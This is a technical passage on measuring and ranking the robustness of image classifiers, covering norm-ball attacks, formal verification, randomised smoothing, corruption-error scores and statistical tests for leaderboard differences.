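The most basic objection is that fog, dirt and rotation usually move an image far outside a ball of radius 8/255. An attacker in the real world may put a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly. *RobustBench* concedes that resistance to small norm-ball changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use.

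According to Croce and colleagues, adversarial training can have benefits beyond security. It can make networks easier to interpret and more useful as a starting point for other tasks, and the networks often do better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 others from RobustBench, and concludes that a network that resists small changes does not necessarily categorise images as people do.

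Dai and colleagues introduced MultiRobustBench in 2023 to test more kinds of change. According to Talluri, it runs nine attacks at 20 strengths each on 16 networks, for 2,880 combinations. Networks with better average scores could still do very badly in the worst case. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

Averaging robust accuracy over several attacks can hide a classifier's weakness against an attacker who can choose the most effective attack for each image. Suppose robust accuracy is 60%, 50% and 40% under three attacks, an average of 50%. Against such an attacker it is at most 40%, and it would be 0% if every image were misclassified under at least one of the three.

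The worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest attacks in the suite, because any classifier fails if the allowed changes are large enough. A score below random guessing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether people could still recognise the images. Publishing a separate curve for each type of attack would show which changes make the classifier fail and how large they have to be.

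## Proving that a region contains no failure

An attack can miss a failure that exists in a norm ball. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no image in the ball makes the classifier fail, by analysing the whole ball at once. Certified accuracy is the share of seed images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under an attack such as AutoAttack.

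In the previous section's example, a classifier labelled 900 of 1,000 seed images correctly and an attack found failures around 350 of those, so robust accuracy was at most 55%. Suppose a verifier now proves that the balls around 480 of the remaining 550 images contain no failure. Robust accuracy must then be between 48% and 55%. The other 70 images are undecided, because the attack found no failure around them but the verifier couldn't prove there was none. A better attack or verifier might settle some of them.

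Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which report whether a failure exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that there is no failure or give up. A conservative method may give up even when the ball contains no failure, and an exact method can run out of time, so an undecided image does not count as a failure.

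### Pushing intervals through a network

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel may take. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the final range for the score s is entirely below 0, the classifier can't fail anywhere in the region.

Take an image with a single pixel x, a seed value of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The toy network has two neurons, which output 0 whenever their sum is negative:

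h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.15

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1. Adding the two upper limits gives a score of up to 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the verifier can't rule out a failure, even though the region contains none. The first neuron reaches 0.1 only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4, so they never reach it together, and the true maximum score is −0.05. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same pixel. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the error grows.

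Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | −0.15 to −0.05 |

Both halves are now safe, and together they cover the whole region.

Modern verifiers also use tighter bounds before splitting. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron's output with a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. Between 0.4 and 0.6, h₁ is never above 0.5 × (x − 0.4), and h₂ is never above 0.5 × (0.6 − x). When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves 0.1, so the score is at most −0.05, which proves the whole region safe without a split.

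Larger networks usually need both techniques. Halving the range of every pixel value would divide a ball around a CIFAR-10 image into 2^3,072 pieces, so verifiers for images mostly split on neurons instead. One branch assumes that a neuron's sum is negative and the other that it is positive. Each extra neuron can still double the number of branches, so 40 neurons could produce about a trillion. The actual number is often much smaller because the verifier stops splitting a branch as soon as its bounds prove it safe, but it still runs out of time on hard cases.

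### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier around it, called the smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the original network would give most often to noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

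R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates them:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence.
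4. If the bound is above one half, set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, give no answer.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "dog". The lower bound on p_A is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57.

The proof works because moving the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the network that would lose the most "dog" answers from such a shift is one that separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that network, a move of 0.25 leaves "dog" with a probability of at least Φ(2.29 − 1), or 90%. The probability falls to 50% only at a distance of 0.57. They also proved that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

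A radius of 0.57 is small for a full-size photograph, which moves by 1.52 when brightened by a single 8-bit step. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

The guarantee is statistical, with a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius is wrong. It relies on the same kind of confidence bound as a failure rate estimated from random samples, but here the bound is used to draw a conclusion about the worst image in the ball. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may fail on images inside the radius, so a buyer who installs it without the noise and the vote gets no guarantee.

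With 100 noisy copies per photograph, the smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and gave no prediction for 12% of ImageNet photographs. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. Certifying a photograph took 110 seconds. Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but hides more detail. In 2019, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. The best one for a radius of 3 had a certified accuracy of 12% and a clean accuracy of 44%.

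### Checking every distinct image

Some regions contain so few different images that a tester can test the classifier on all of them. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a tool built on this idea. A brightness setting can be any real number, but pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so brightening an image by 7.3 steps and then rounding gives the same image as brightening it by 7. A tester therefore needs to check only the 511 whole-number settings from −255 to 255.

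The same reasoning works for other changes. If a contrast change multiplies every pixel value by a factor, each of the 256 possible values can become at most 256 different values, so at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 factors need checking. When an image rotates, each pixel moves along a circle. If the program rounds to the nearest pixel position, the pixel changes position only at certain angles. With n pixels and at most n positions for each, there are at most about n² such angles.

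| Change to a 224 × 224 image | Range tested | Settings to check | Growth with the number of pixels, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 steps | 200 | None |
| Shift | Up to 10 pixels | 400 | n |
| Contrast | Factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | None |
| Covering part of the image with a fixed patch | Every position | 33,856 | n |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | n² |
| Shear (slanting the image) | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | n³ |

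VeriVis needs no access to the network's internals, and its running time depends mainly on the number of settings. For the classifier VGG-19, checking one photograph took 5 seconds for brightness, 12 minutes for rotation and 31 minutes for shear.

Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer cars, and found failures in all 15. An average of about 10% of rotations within 2° changed ResNet-50's prediction across ten photographs. VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many failing brightness settings as a gradient-based search. That figure somewhat overstates VeriVis's advantage, because a worst-case test needs only one failure per image.

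Proofs of safety were less common. The classifier MobileNet kept its answer under every tested setting for 31.7% of 100,000 photographs, averaged over four changes: a median blur, replacing each pixel with the darkest value nearby, replacing it with the brightest, and reflection. Each change has only three or four settings, so each proof consists of three or four ordinary tests. VeriVis also uses the own-answer oracle, which checks only that the answer stays the same, so MobileNet, whose clean accuracy was 70.7%, may have given some of these photographs the same wrong label under every setting.

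When every pixel can change independently, there are too many possible images to check, so VeriVis can't verify norm balls or random noise. Pei and colleagues also exclude realistic lighting with moving shadows, which they think testers may only be able to check by sampling. Combinations of changes also quickly take a lot of computation, since nine blur sizes, 200 brightness settings and 400 shifts make 720,000 images per photograph.

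The rotation count also relies on rounding to the nearest pixel. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) uses bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and describes it as the most common way to fill in a rotated image. Blending changes pixel values gradually as the angle grows, so many more angles produce distinct images, and a proof that assumes rounding does not cover them.

Other verifiers handle such movements without listing the images. As *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) explains, they calculate bounds on all the images a movement can produce, then propagate these bounds through the network. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies a proof method for camera movement to a classifier that indicates to pilots whether a runway is visible. The method certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres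 and 1% for rotations of 1°, on a classifier not trained for robustness. Some uncertified images may be safe but have bounds too loose to prove it.

### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems with time limits and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Its results on image classifiers were as follows.

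| Networks | Parameters | Region | Problems | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | L-infinity, 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | L-infinity, radius 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Around one image | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
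| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Around one image | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one changed pixel to all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The organisers of several problem sets removed images that were too easy, so these shares are not certified accuracies. They do show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third of those for the tiny transformers undecided. Changing one pixel probably leaves most of VGG-16's neurons firmly on or off, so the verifier has few neurons to split into separate cases. Transformers contain more complicated operations, which are harder to bound. Verifiers outside the competition may handle larger networks or regions.

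A proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. In the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with an AI coding tool. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had removed most images with known failures, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, and the rounding can matter when the score is very close to 0. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that other programs can check.

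### Whether proof can rank large classifiers

One of the competition's problem sets comes from six networks that researchers trained using a method designed to make proofs easier. Before the competition, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the percentage of undecided images to the certified accuracy gives the highest possible robust accuracy.

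| Images and L-infinity radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
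| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't establish which network is more robust. At 2/255, the narrower network leads by almost six points in certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust if most of its undecided images are safe. The verifier spent nearly 35 days of computing time on the images it failed to decide.

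Proof can show that one classifier is more robust than another only when its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. At 8/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy of 35.49% puts it above the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which scored 0.00% under attack. The comparison with MeanSparse, the CIFAR-10 leader, is less clear. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is higher than CNN-7's clean accuracy, but its lower limit is 0% because there is no proof for any of its images. Ranking the two by certified accuracy would put CNN-7 first mainly because it is easier to verify.

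Testers can't yet use proof to produce a general ranking of large ImageNet classifiers over norm balls. Randomised smoothing works on classifiers of that size, but the resulting ranking is of their smoothed versions, and the order may depend on the noise level and radius. Testers can rank classifiers on brightness changes or small shifts by checking every distinct image, but they can't do this for noise. For full norm balls, they can publish upper and lower limits for each classifier and treat classifiers with overlapping ranges as tied.

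## Turning failure rates into a ranking

A test run produces a table of failure rates, with a row for each classifier and a column for each corruption or norm ball. If one classifier has the lowest rate in every column, it comes first under any sensible scoring rule. Usually each classifier does better in some columns and worse in others, so which one comes first can depend on the scoring rule.

### Averaging rates or pooling tests

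Ballista's ranking of operating systems used the mean of the functions' failure rates. The counts that Kropp and colleagues published also allow a pooled rate, which is all failed tests divided by all tests. The two rules give different orders for the top six systems:

| System | Functions tested | Mean of the functions' rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIX | 186 | 9.99% (1st) | 18.1% (3rd) |
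| LynxOS | 223 | 11.89% (2nd) | 19.1% (5th) |
| Linux | 190 | 12.54% (3rd) | 18.6% (4th) |
| Irix | 226 | 12.62% (4th) | 16.5% (1st) |
| HP-UX | 186 | 13.05% (5th) | 19.5% (6th) |
| SunOS | 233 | 14.55% (6th) | 16.6% (2nd) |

Pooling gives a function with 3,120 tests 240 times the weight of one with 13, so Irix and SunOS must do relatively well on functions with many tests. Irix ranks first by pooling, but one of its functions, munmap(), crashed the whole machine, and someone had to restart it by hand. No AIX function did this, and neither rate includes this difference.

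The tests also covered a slightly different set of functions on each system, because vendors supplied different numbers of them. Suppose Irix had all 186 of AIX's functions plus 40 others. If those 40 failed 25% of their tests on average, the two systems would have the same failure rate on the functions they shared, and AIX would lead only because it lacked the other 40. Comparing two systems only on shared functions avoids this problem, though the robustness of those functions doesn't help a buyer who needs a missing one.

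In a classifier suite with the same number of images for every corruption, pooling and averaging give the same result. They differ when some corruptions have more settings than others. In VLM-RobustBench, a suite for vision-language models, one score averages over the 49 types of change and another over all 133 settings. Turning the image upside down has only one setting, so it makes up 1/49 of the first score and 1/133 of the second.

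### Mean corruption error

Plain averages give a lot of weight to corruptions that are hard for every classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to adjust for difficulty, so they divided each classifier's errors by those of a baseline classifier, AlexNet. For corruption c, with the sums running over the five severities, the corruption error is

CE_c = (sum of the classifier's error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

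The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. An mCE of 75% means that the classifier's error rate is, on average over the corruptions, three-quarters of AlexNet's, not that the classifier fails on 75% of images.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on all images, damaged or not. The relative mCE therefore looks only at how much performance declines. It subtracts the clean error rate from every term before dividing:

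Relative CE_c = (sum of the classifier's error rates − 5 × its clean error rate) / (the same for AlexNet)

Suppose a classifier with a clean error of 24% has error rates of 30%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 70% at the five severities, which add up to 240. Suppose also that the five rates for AlexNet, which has a clean error of 43.5%, add up to 380. Then CE is 240/380, or 63%, and relative CE is (240 − 120)/(380 − 217.5), or 74%.

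Hendrycks and Dietterich's results from 2019 include a pair of classifiers that swap places:

| Classifier | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than DenseNet-121 on clean photographs but does worse on both corruption scores. Its relative mCE is above 100%, so by this measure corruption reduces its accuracy more than AlexNet's, although it still makes far fewer errors in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet.

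Relative mCE can rank a bad classifier first, because a classifier that already fails on clean images has less room to get worse on corrupted ones. In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) tested five networks that diagnose diseases from photographs of mango leaves, with ResNet-101 as the baseline. The five included LCNN, a small network designed for the task.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
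|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 0.5% | 48.9% | 134.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.6% | 63.4% | 175.2% |
| Xception | 2.1% | 94.5% | 260.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 31.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9% | 105.3% | 135.9% |

ResNet-101 ranks fourth by mCE and first by relative mCE, but it misdiagnoses almost a third of undamaged leaves, so few growers would choose it over LCNN.

The relative score also becomes unstable when the baseline hardly declines. Brightening the leaves had little effect on ResNet-101, so the other networks' declines were divided by a small number, and Xception got a relative CE of 870% for brightness. This one corruption out of 19 adds 46 points to Xception's average. The decline in percentage points, without any baseline, is easier to interpret and doesn't have this problem.

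### How the baseline can choose the winner

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a ResNet-18 as its baseline, points out that a shared baseline doesn't change the order of classifiers on any single corruption. But it can change their order on the average. Suppose classifiers X and Y have these error rates on two corruptions:

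| | Noise | Blur | Average of the ratios for X | Average of the ratios for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 40% | | |
| Y | 60% | 22% | | |
| Baseline 1 | 80% | 40% | (0.50 + 1.00)/2 = 0.75 | (0.75 + 0.55)/2 = 0.65 |
| Baseline 2 | 40% | 80% | (1.00 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75 | (1.50 + 0.275)/2 = 0.89 |

Y ranks higher with the first baseline and X with the second, although neither classifier has changed. Dividing by the baseline's error weights each corruption by 1 over that error, so the corruptions on which the baseline happened to have the lowest error count most.

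The same reversal occurs in real data. Preethi and colleagues published the accuracy of nine networks under each of the ten corruptions in uTHCD-C, their suite of Tamil handwriting, with VGG16-BN as the baseline. Recalculating the scores from these figures with another of the nine networks, MnasNet, as the baseline changes the winner:

| Network | Average error rate | mCE, VGG16-BN as baseline | mCE, MnasNet as baseline |
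|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 31.2% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNet | 31.5% | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Without a baseline, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet score almost the same. Under Gaussian noise, ConvNeXt is wrong on 2.7% of characters, EfficientNet on 28.5% and VGG16-BN on 13.9%. Using VGG16-BN as the baseline gives EfficientNet a ratio of 2.05 (28.5% divided by 13.9%), which makes its average much worse. MnasNet is wrong on 99.2% of the noisy characters, so using it as the baseline gives ratios of 0.03 for ConvNeXt and 0.29 for EfficientNet, and ConvNeXt's large advantage on noise has little effect on the averages.

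The geometric mean removes this dependence. Instead of adding the n ratios and dividing by n, the tester multiplies them and takes the nth root. Changing the baseline then scales every classifier's score by the same factor, which can't affect the order. With the first baseline, X scores √(0.50 × 1.00) = 0.71 and Y scores √(0.75 × 0.55) = 0.64. The second baseline gives the same two scores, so Y ranks ahead of X with both.

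However, the geometric mean no longer corresponds to a number of failures. Y ranks above X although it fails more often when both corruptions are equally common (41% against 40%). Reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% improves the geometric mean as much as reducing one from 80% to 40%, although the second change prevents 40 times as many failures. A classifier with no errors on one corruption gets a perfect score of 0 however badly it does on the others. The score is also unreliable whenever a rate is based on only a few failures.

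Hendrycks and Dietterich also mention using a baseline that is always wrong, which makes mCE the plain average of the error rates. This seems the best default for a new suite because the average is a failure rate under an explicit assumption, that all corruptions and severities are equally likely, and it doesn't depend on another classifier's weaknesses. mCE with AlexNet as the baseline remains useful for comparison with earlier ImageNet-C results that used it.

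Published figures called mCE are often not comparable. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses the name for the plain average. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a suite of medical images, divides by AlexNet's errors but uses the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class, instead of the ordinary error rate. This is a sensible choice when the rare class is the disease. If 90 of 100 scans are healthy and a classifier calls all 100 healthy, its error is 10% but its balanced error is 50%.

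### Which images count

Leaving out images that a classifier gets wrong before any damage can also change the winner. PRBench, the benchmark of robustness to random noise, reports how often a classifier stays correct on images it labelled correctly without noise. Multiplying this score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that it labels correctly both before the noise and on a random noisy copy. For the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the results of Zhang and colleagues become:

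| Noise radius | Ordinary training, correct images only | Adversarial training, correct images only | Ordinary training, all images | Adversarial training, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.63% | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 76.19% | 97.89% | 72.3% | 82.1% |
| 0.12 | 47.07% | 94.85% | 44.6% | 79.5% |

At a radius of 0.03, adversarial training is two points better on the correctly classified images but nine points worse on all images, because its clean accuracy is lower (83.83% against 94.85%). At the two larger radii, it is better on both. The figures for all images slightly understate accuracy on noisy images, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

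Zhang and colleagues defend excluding misclassified images by arguing that keeping a wrong answer under noise is not meaningful robustness. They quote another paper's view that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. That seems right, but it is a reason to count these images as failures, as the last two columns do, rather than exclude them. PRBench counts them as failures when it measures accuracy under attack, so neighbouring columns of its results have different denominators.

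Leaving out the images a classifier mislabels without noise also means that each classifier is tested on different images. The ordinarily trained network is tested on about 11 more images in every 100, and these are probably among the harder ones. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of noise could use only the images that both networks label correctly without it, but this set depends on which classifiers are compared and shrinks when a weak one is added. For a buyer, the relevant figure is nearly always the failure rate across all images.

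### The average, the worst case and the weights

An average can hide a condition in which a classifier is useless, so Saxena and colleagues report several scores for the models in VLM-RobustBench. Their mCE uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy as its baseline. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, that model is Gemma-3-12B. Adding a model with lower clean accuracy would change the baseline and perhaps the ranking.

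Another of their scores, mRCE, sounds like relative mCE but works differently. Vision-language models can answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the image at all. The visual gain is the model's accuracy with the clean image minus its accuracy with no image. For each setting,

RCE = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images) / visual gain

and mRCE is the average over the 133 settings. An RCE of 100% means that the damage has cancelled the whole benefit of having an image. The worst-case drop is the largest loss of accuracy in any of the settings, and subtracting it from clean accuracy gives the model's lowest accuracy. Five of the nine models scored as follows on MMBench, with ranks among all nine in brackets:

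| Model | mCE | mRCE | Worst-case drop | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62.9% (1) | 3.5% (1) | 29.4 points (2=) | 61.3% (2) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% (3) | 3.9% (2) | 26.3 points (1) | 62.1% (1) |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.2% (4) | 4.4% (3) | 33.9 points (9) | 54.5% (8) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 92.0% (7) | 6.0% (6) | 29.4 points (2=) | 57.2% (5) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% (9) | 6.4% (7) | 32.1 points (7) | 53.2% (9) |

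Molmo2-8B ranks third by mRCE and last by worst-case drop, so it loses little accuracy under most changes but a lot under at least one. Gemma-3-12B has a smaller worst-case drop but lower clean accuracy, so its lowest accuracy is even lower than Molmo2-8B's. For a user concerned about the worst condition, accuracy in that condition is a more useful measure than the drop.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the two averages rank different models first. InternVL3.5-14B is first by mCE and fifth by mRCE, while Qwen3-VL-4B is first by mRCE and sixth by mCE. Qwen3-VL-4B's mRCE is −6.8%, so it did slightly better on altered images than on clean ones. mRCE is the average drop divided by the model's visual gain, which was only 7.1 points here, so the improvement is about half a point, or three questions out of 532. All 133 drops are measured from the same clean score, and if that score were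 slightly low by chance, every drop would look smaller. Saxena and colleagues treat this result as a sign that the model hardly relies on the images. Dividing by such a small gain makes mRCE a poor basis for ranking it.

Worst-case scores are also sensitive to chance, because bad luck has probably inflated the largest of 133 measured drops. The two Molmo2 models differ by 0.8 points in their worst-case drops, about seven questions out of 869. Adding settings to a suite can increase the worst-case drop but never reduce it, so worst-case scores from suites of different sizes are not comparable. Average and worst-case scores can conflict in forecasting too. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecasting method can lower its average error under faulty sensors and still have one severe failure.

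An equal average is a choice of weights, and that choice can affect the ranking, as it does for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, which were almost level on Tamil characters. ConvNeXt's average error rate is 28.7% on the three kinds of noise and 32.3% on the other seven corruptions, while EfficientNet's is 52.3% and 22.5%. ConvNeXt has the lower overall average if noise makes up more than 29% of the total weight. The suite gives noise 30%, only because three of the ten corruptions are noise. If Preethi and colleagues had included one fewer noise corruption, or one more kind of blur, EfficientNet might well have had the lower average.

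Testers can publish this break-even weight for any two classifiers near the top. A buyer who expects a clean, well-lit scanner can see that noise will make up far less than 29% of the damage, and choose EfficientNet. If the break-even weight is extreme, such as 95%, the ranking holds for almost everyone.

### Composite scores

Some benchmarks combine robustness with other qualities. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues give each training method a composite score based on clean accuracy, robustness to attacks and to noise, the gap between training and test results, and training time. They rescale each quality so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then add the results with equal weights. Adversarial training methods rank highest.

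This rescaling makes the order of two classifiers depend on which others are present. In the next example, a composite averages accuracy and robustness.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robustness | Composite of A, B and C | Composite after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 80% | 56% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| C | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 30% | 45% | | 0.16 |

Adding D moves B ahead of A, even though D performs very badly. D widens the accuracy scale from 20 points to 60, so A's lead in accuracy counts for less. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at random guessing and 100%, prevents this.

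A deeper problem with composites is that someone has to decide how many points of robustness an hour of training is worth. A company that trains its own networks may have an answer, but a buyer of a finished classifier has no reason to care about training time. The alternative is to list the qualities side by side and drop only the classifiers that another beats on all of them. This is less convenient, but it doesn't impose one user's priorities on everyone else.

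### Whether a difference is real

Two classifiers with identical true failure rates will almost never get identical scores, so the tester needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. The usual standard has two parts. If there is no real difference, the test should report one at most 5% of the time (the significance level), and if there is a difference of a given size, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time (the power). For two true failure rates p₁ and p₂, each classifier needs about

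n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent tests. Separating 1.0% from 1.2% takes 7.85 × 0.02176 / 0.002², or about 43,000 tests per classifier. ImageNet's whole validation set has only 50,000 photographs, and 43 noisy copies of each of 1,000 photographs would not do, because copies of one photograph are not independent. Larger differences are much easier to detect. Separating 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 tests.

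The formula assumes that each classifier gets its own random images. Running both on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, because difficult images tend to be difficult for both. Suppose 10,000 images give these results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 9,860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

A fails on 1.0% of the images and B on 1.2%. If they had been tested on separate sets of images, a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the 60 of the 10,000 images on which exactly one classifier fails. B fails on 40 of these and A on 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen a little over 1% of the time, so the evidence for A is fairly strong. With this much agreement between the classifiers, about 12,000 shared images would give an 80%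 chance of detecting a difference this large.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the general rule for the standard error of the difference between two aggregate scores. If both scores have the same standard error and their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 70% of what it would be if the scores were independent.

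They also warn against the common practice of treating two classifiers as tied when their 95% intervals overlap on a chart. Suppose two independent failure rates are 10.0% and 11.6%, each with a standard error of 0.5 points. Their intervals overlap, running from 9.0% to 11.0% and from 10.6% to 12.6%, but the difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of 0.71 and is significant at the 5% level. Longjohn and colleagues draw 83.4% intervals, which just touch when a difference is on the borderline of significance. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is better still.

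A leaderboard involves many comparisons, and some differences will look significant by chance. Twenty classifiers make 190 pairs, so if they were all equally good, about nine or ten pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.026%. This makes real differences hard to detect, so Longjohn and colleagues compare only the top few models.

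When categories are weighted equally, the one with the fewest images can contribute most of the uncertainty in the average score. In a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues, two models answered 200 questions on one task, 10,000 on another and 20,000 on a third. Model B was truly better by 2.5 points on the first task and equal on the others. The 95% interval for A's average score minus B's ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, and nearly all of this uncertainty came from the 200 questions. Longjohn and colleagues then used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions, and it correctly identified B as better. However, their priors assumed an accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so the analysis favoured B before it used any data. A tester who wants a neutral ranking should give all classifiers the same prior, or use more images for the smallest category.

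These tests all apply to trained classifiers, but someone choosing a network design to train also has to allow for variation between training runs. Preethi and colleagues trained each network five times on different parts of their data. EfficientNet's mCE was 0.91 and GoogLeNet's was 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.16 across the five runs, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The baseline scored 1.00 with a standard deviation of zero only because its errors were divided by those same errors. Any variation in the baseline appears in the other networks' scores instead. De Andrade and colleagues ran no significance tests on their mango-leaf networks and list this among the study's limitations.

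### Uncertainty in the ranks

The tester can use the bootstrap to check how secure a classifier's rank is, such as third place, which pairwise tests don't directly show. The tester again resamples whole seed images, keeping the results of every classifier, including any baseline, under every corruption for each image drawn. The tester then ranks the classifiers in each resample and counts how often each one takes each place.

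If a classifier ranks between second and fifth in the middle 95% of the resamples, its 95% rank interval is 2 to 5. Keeping all the results for an image together during resampling preserves the advantage of paired tests.

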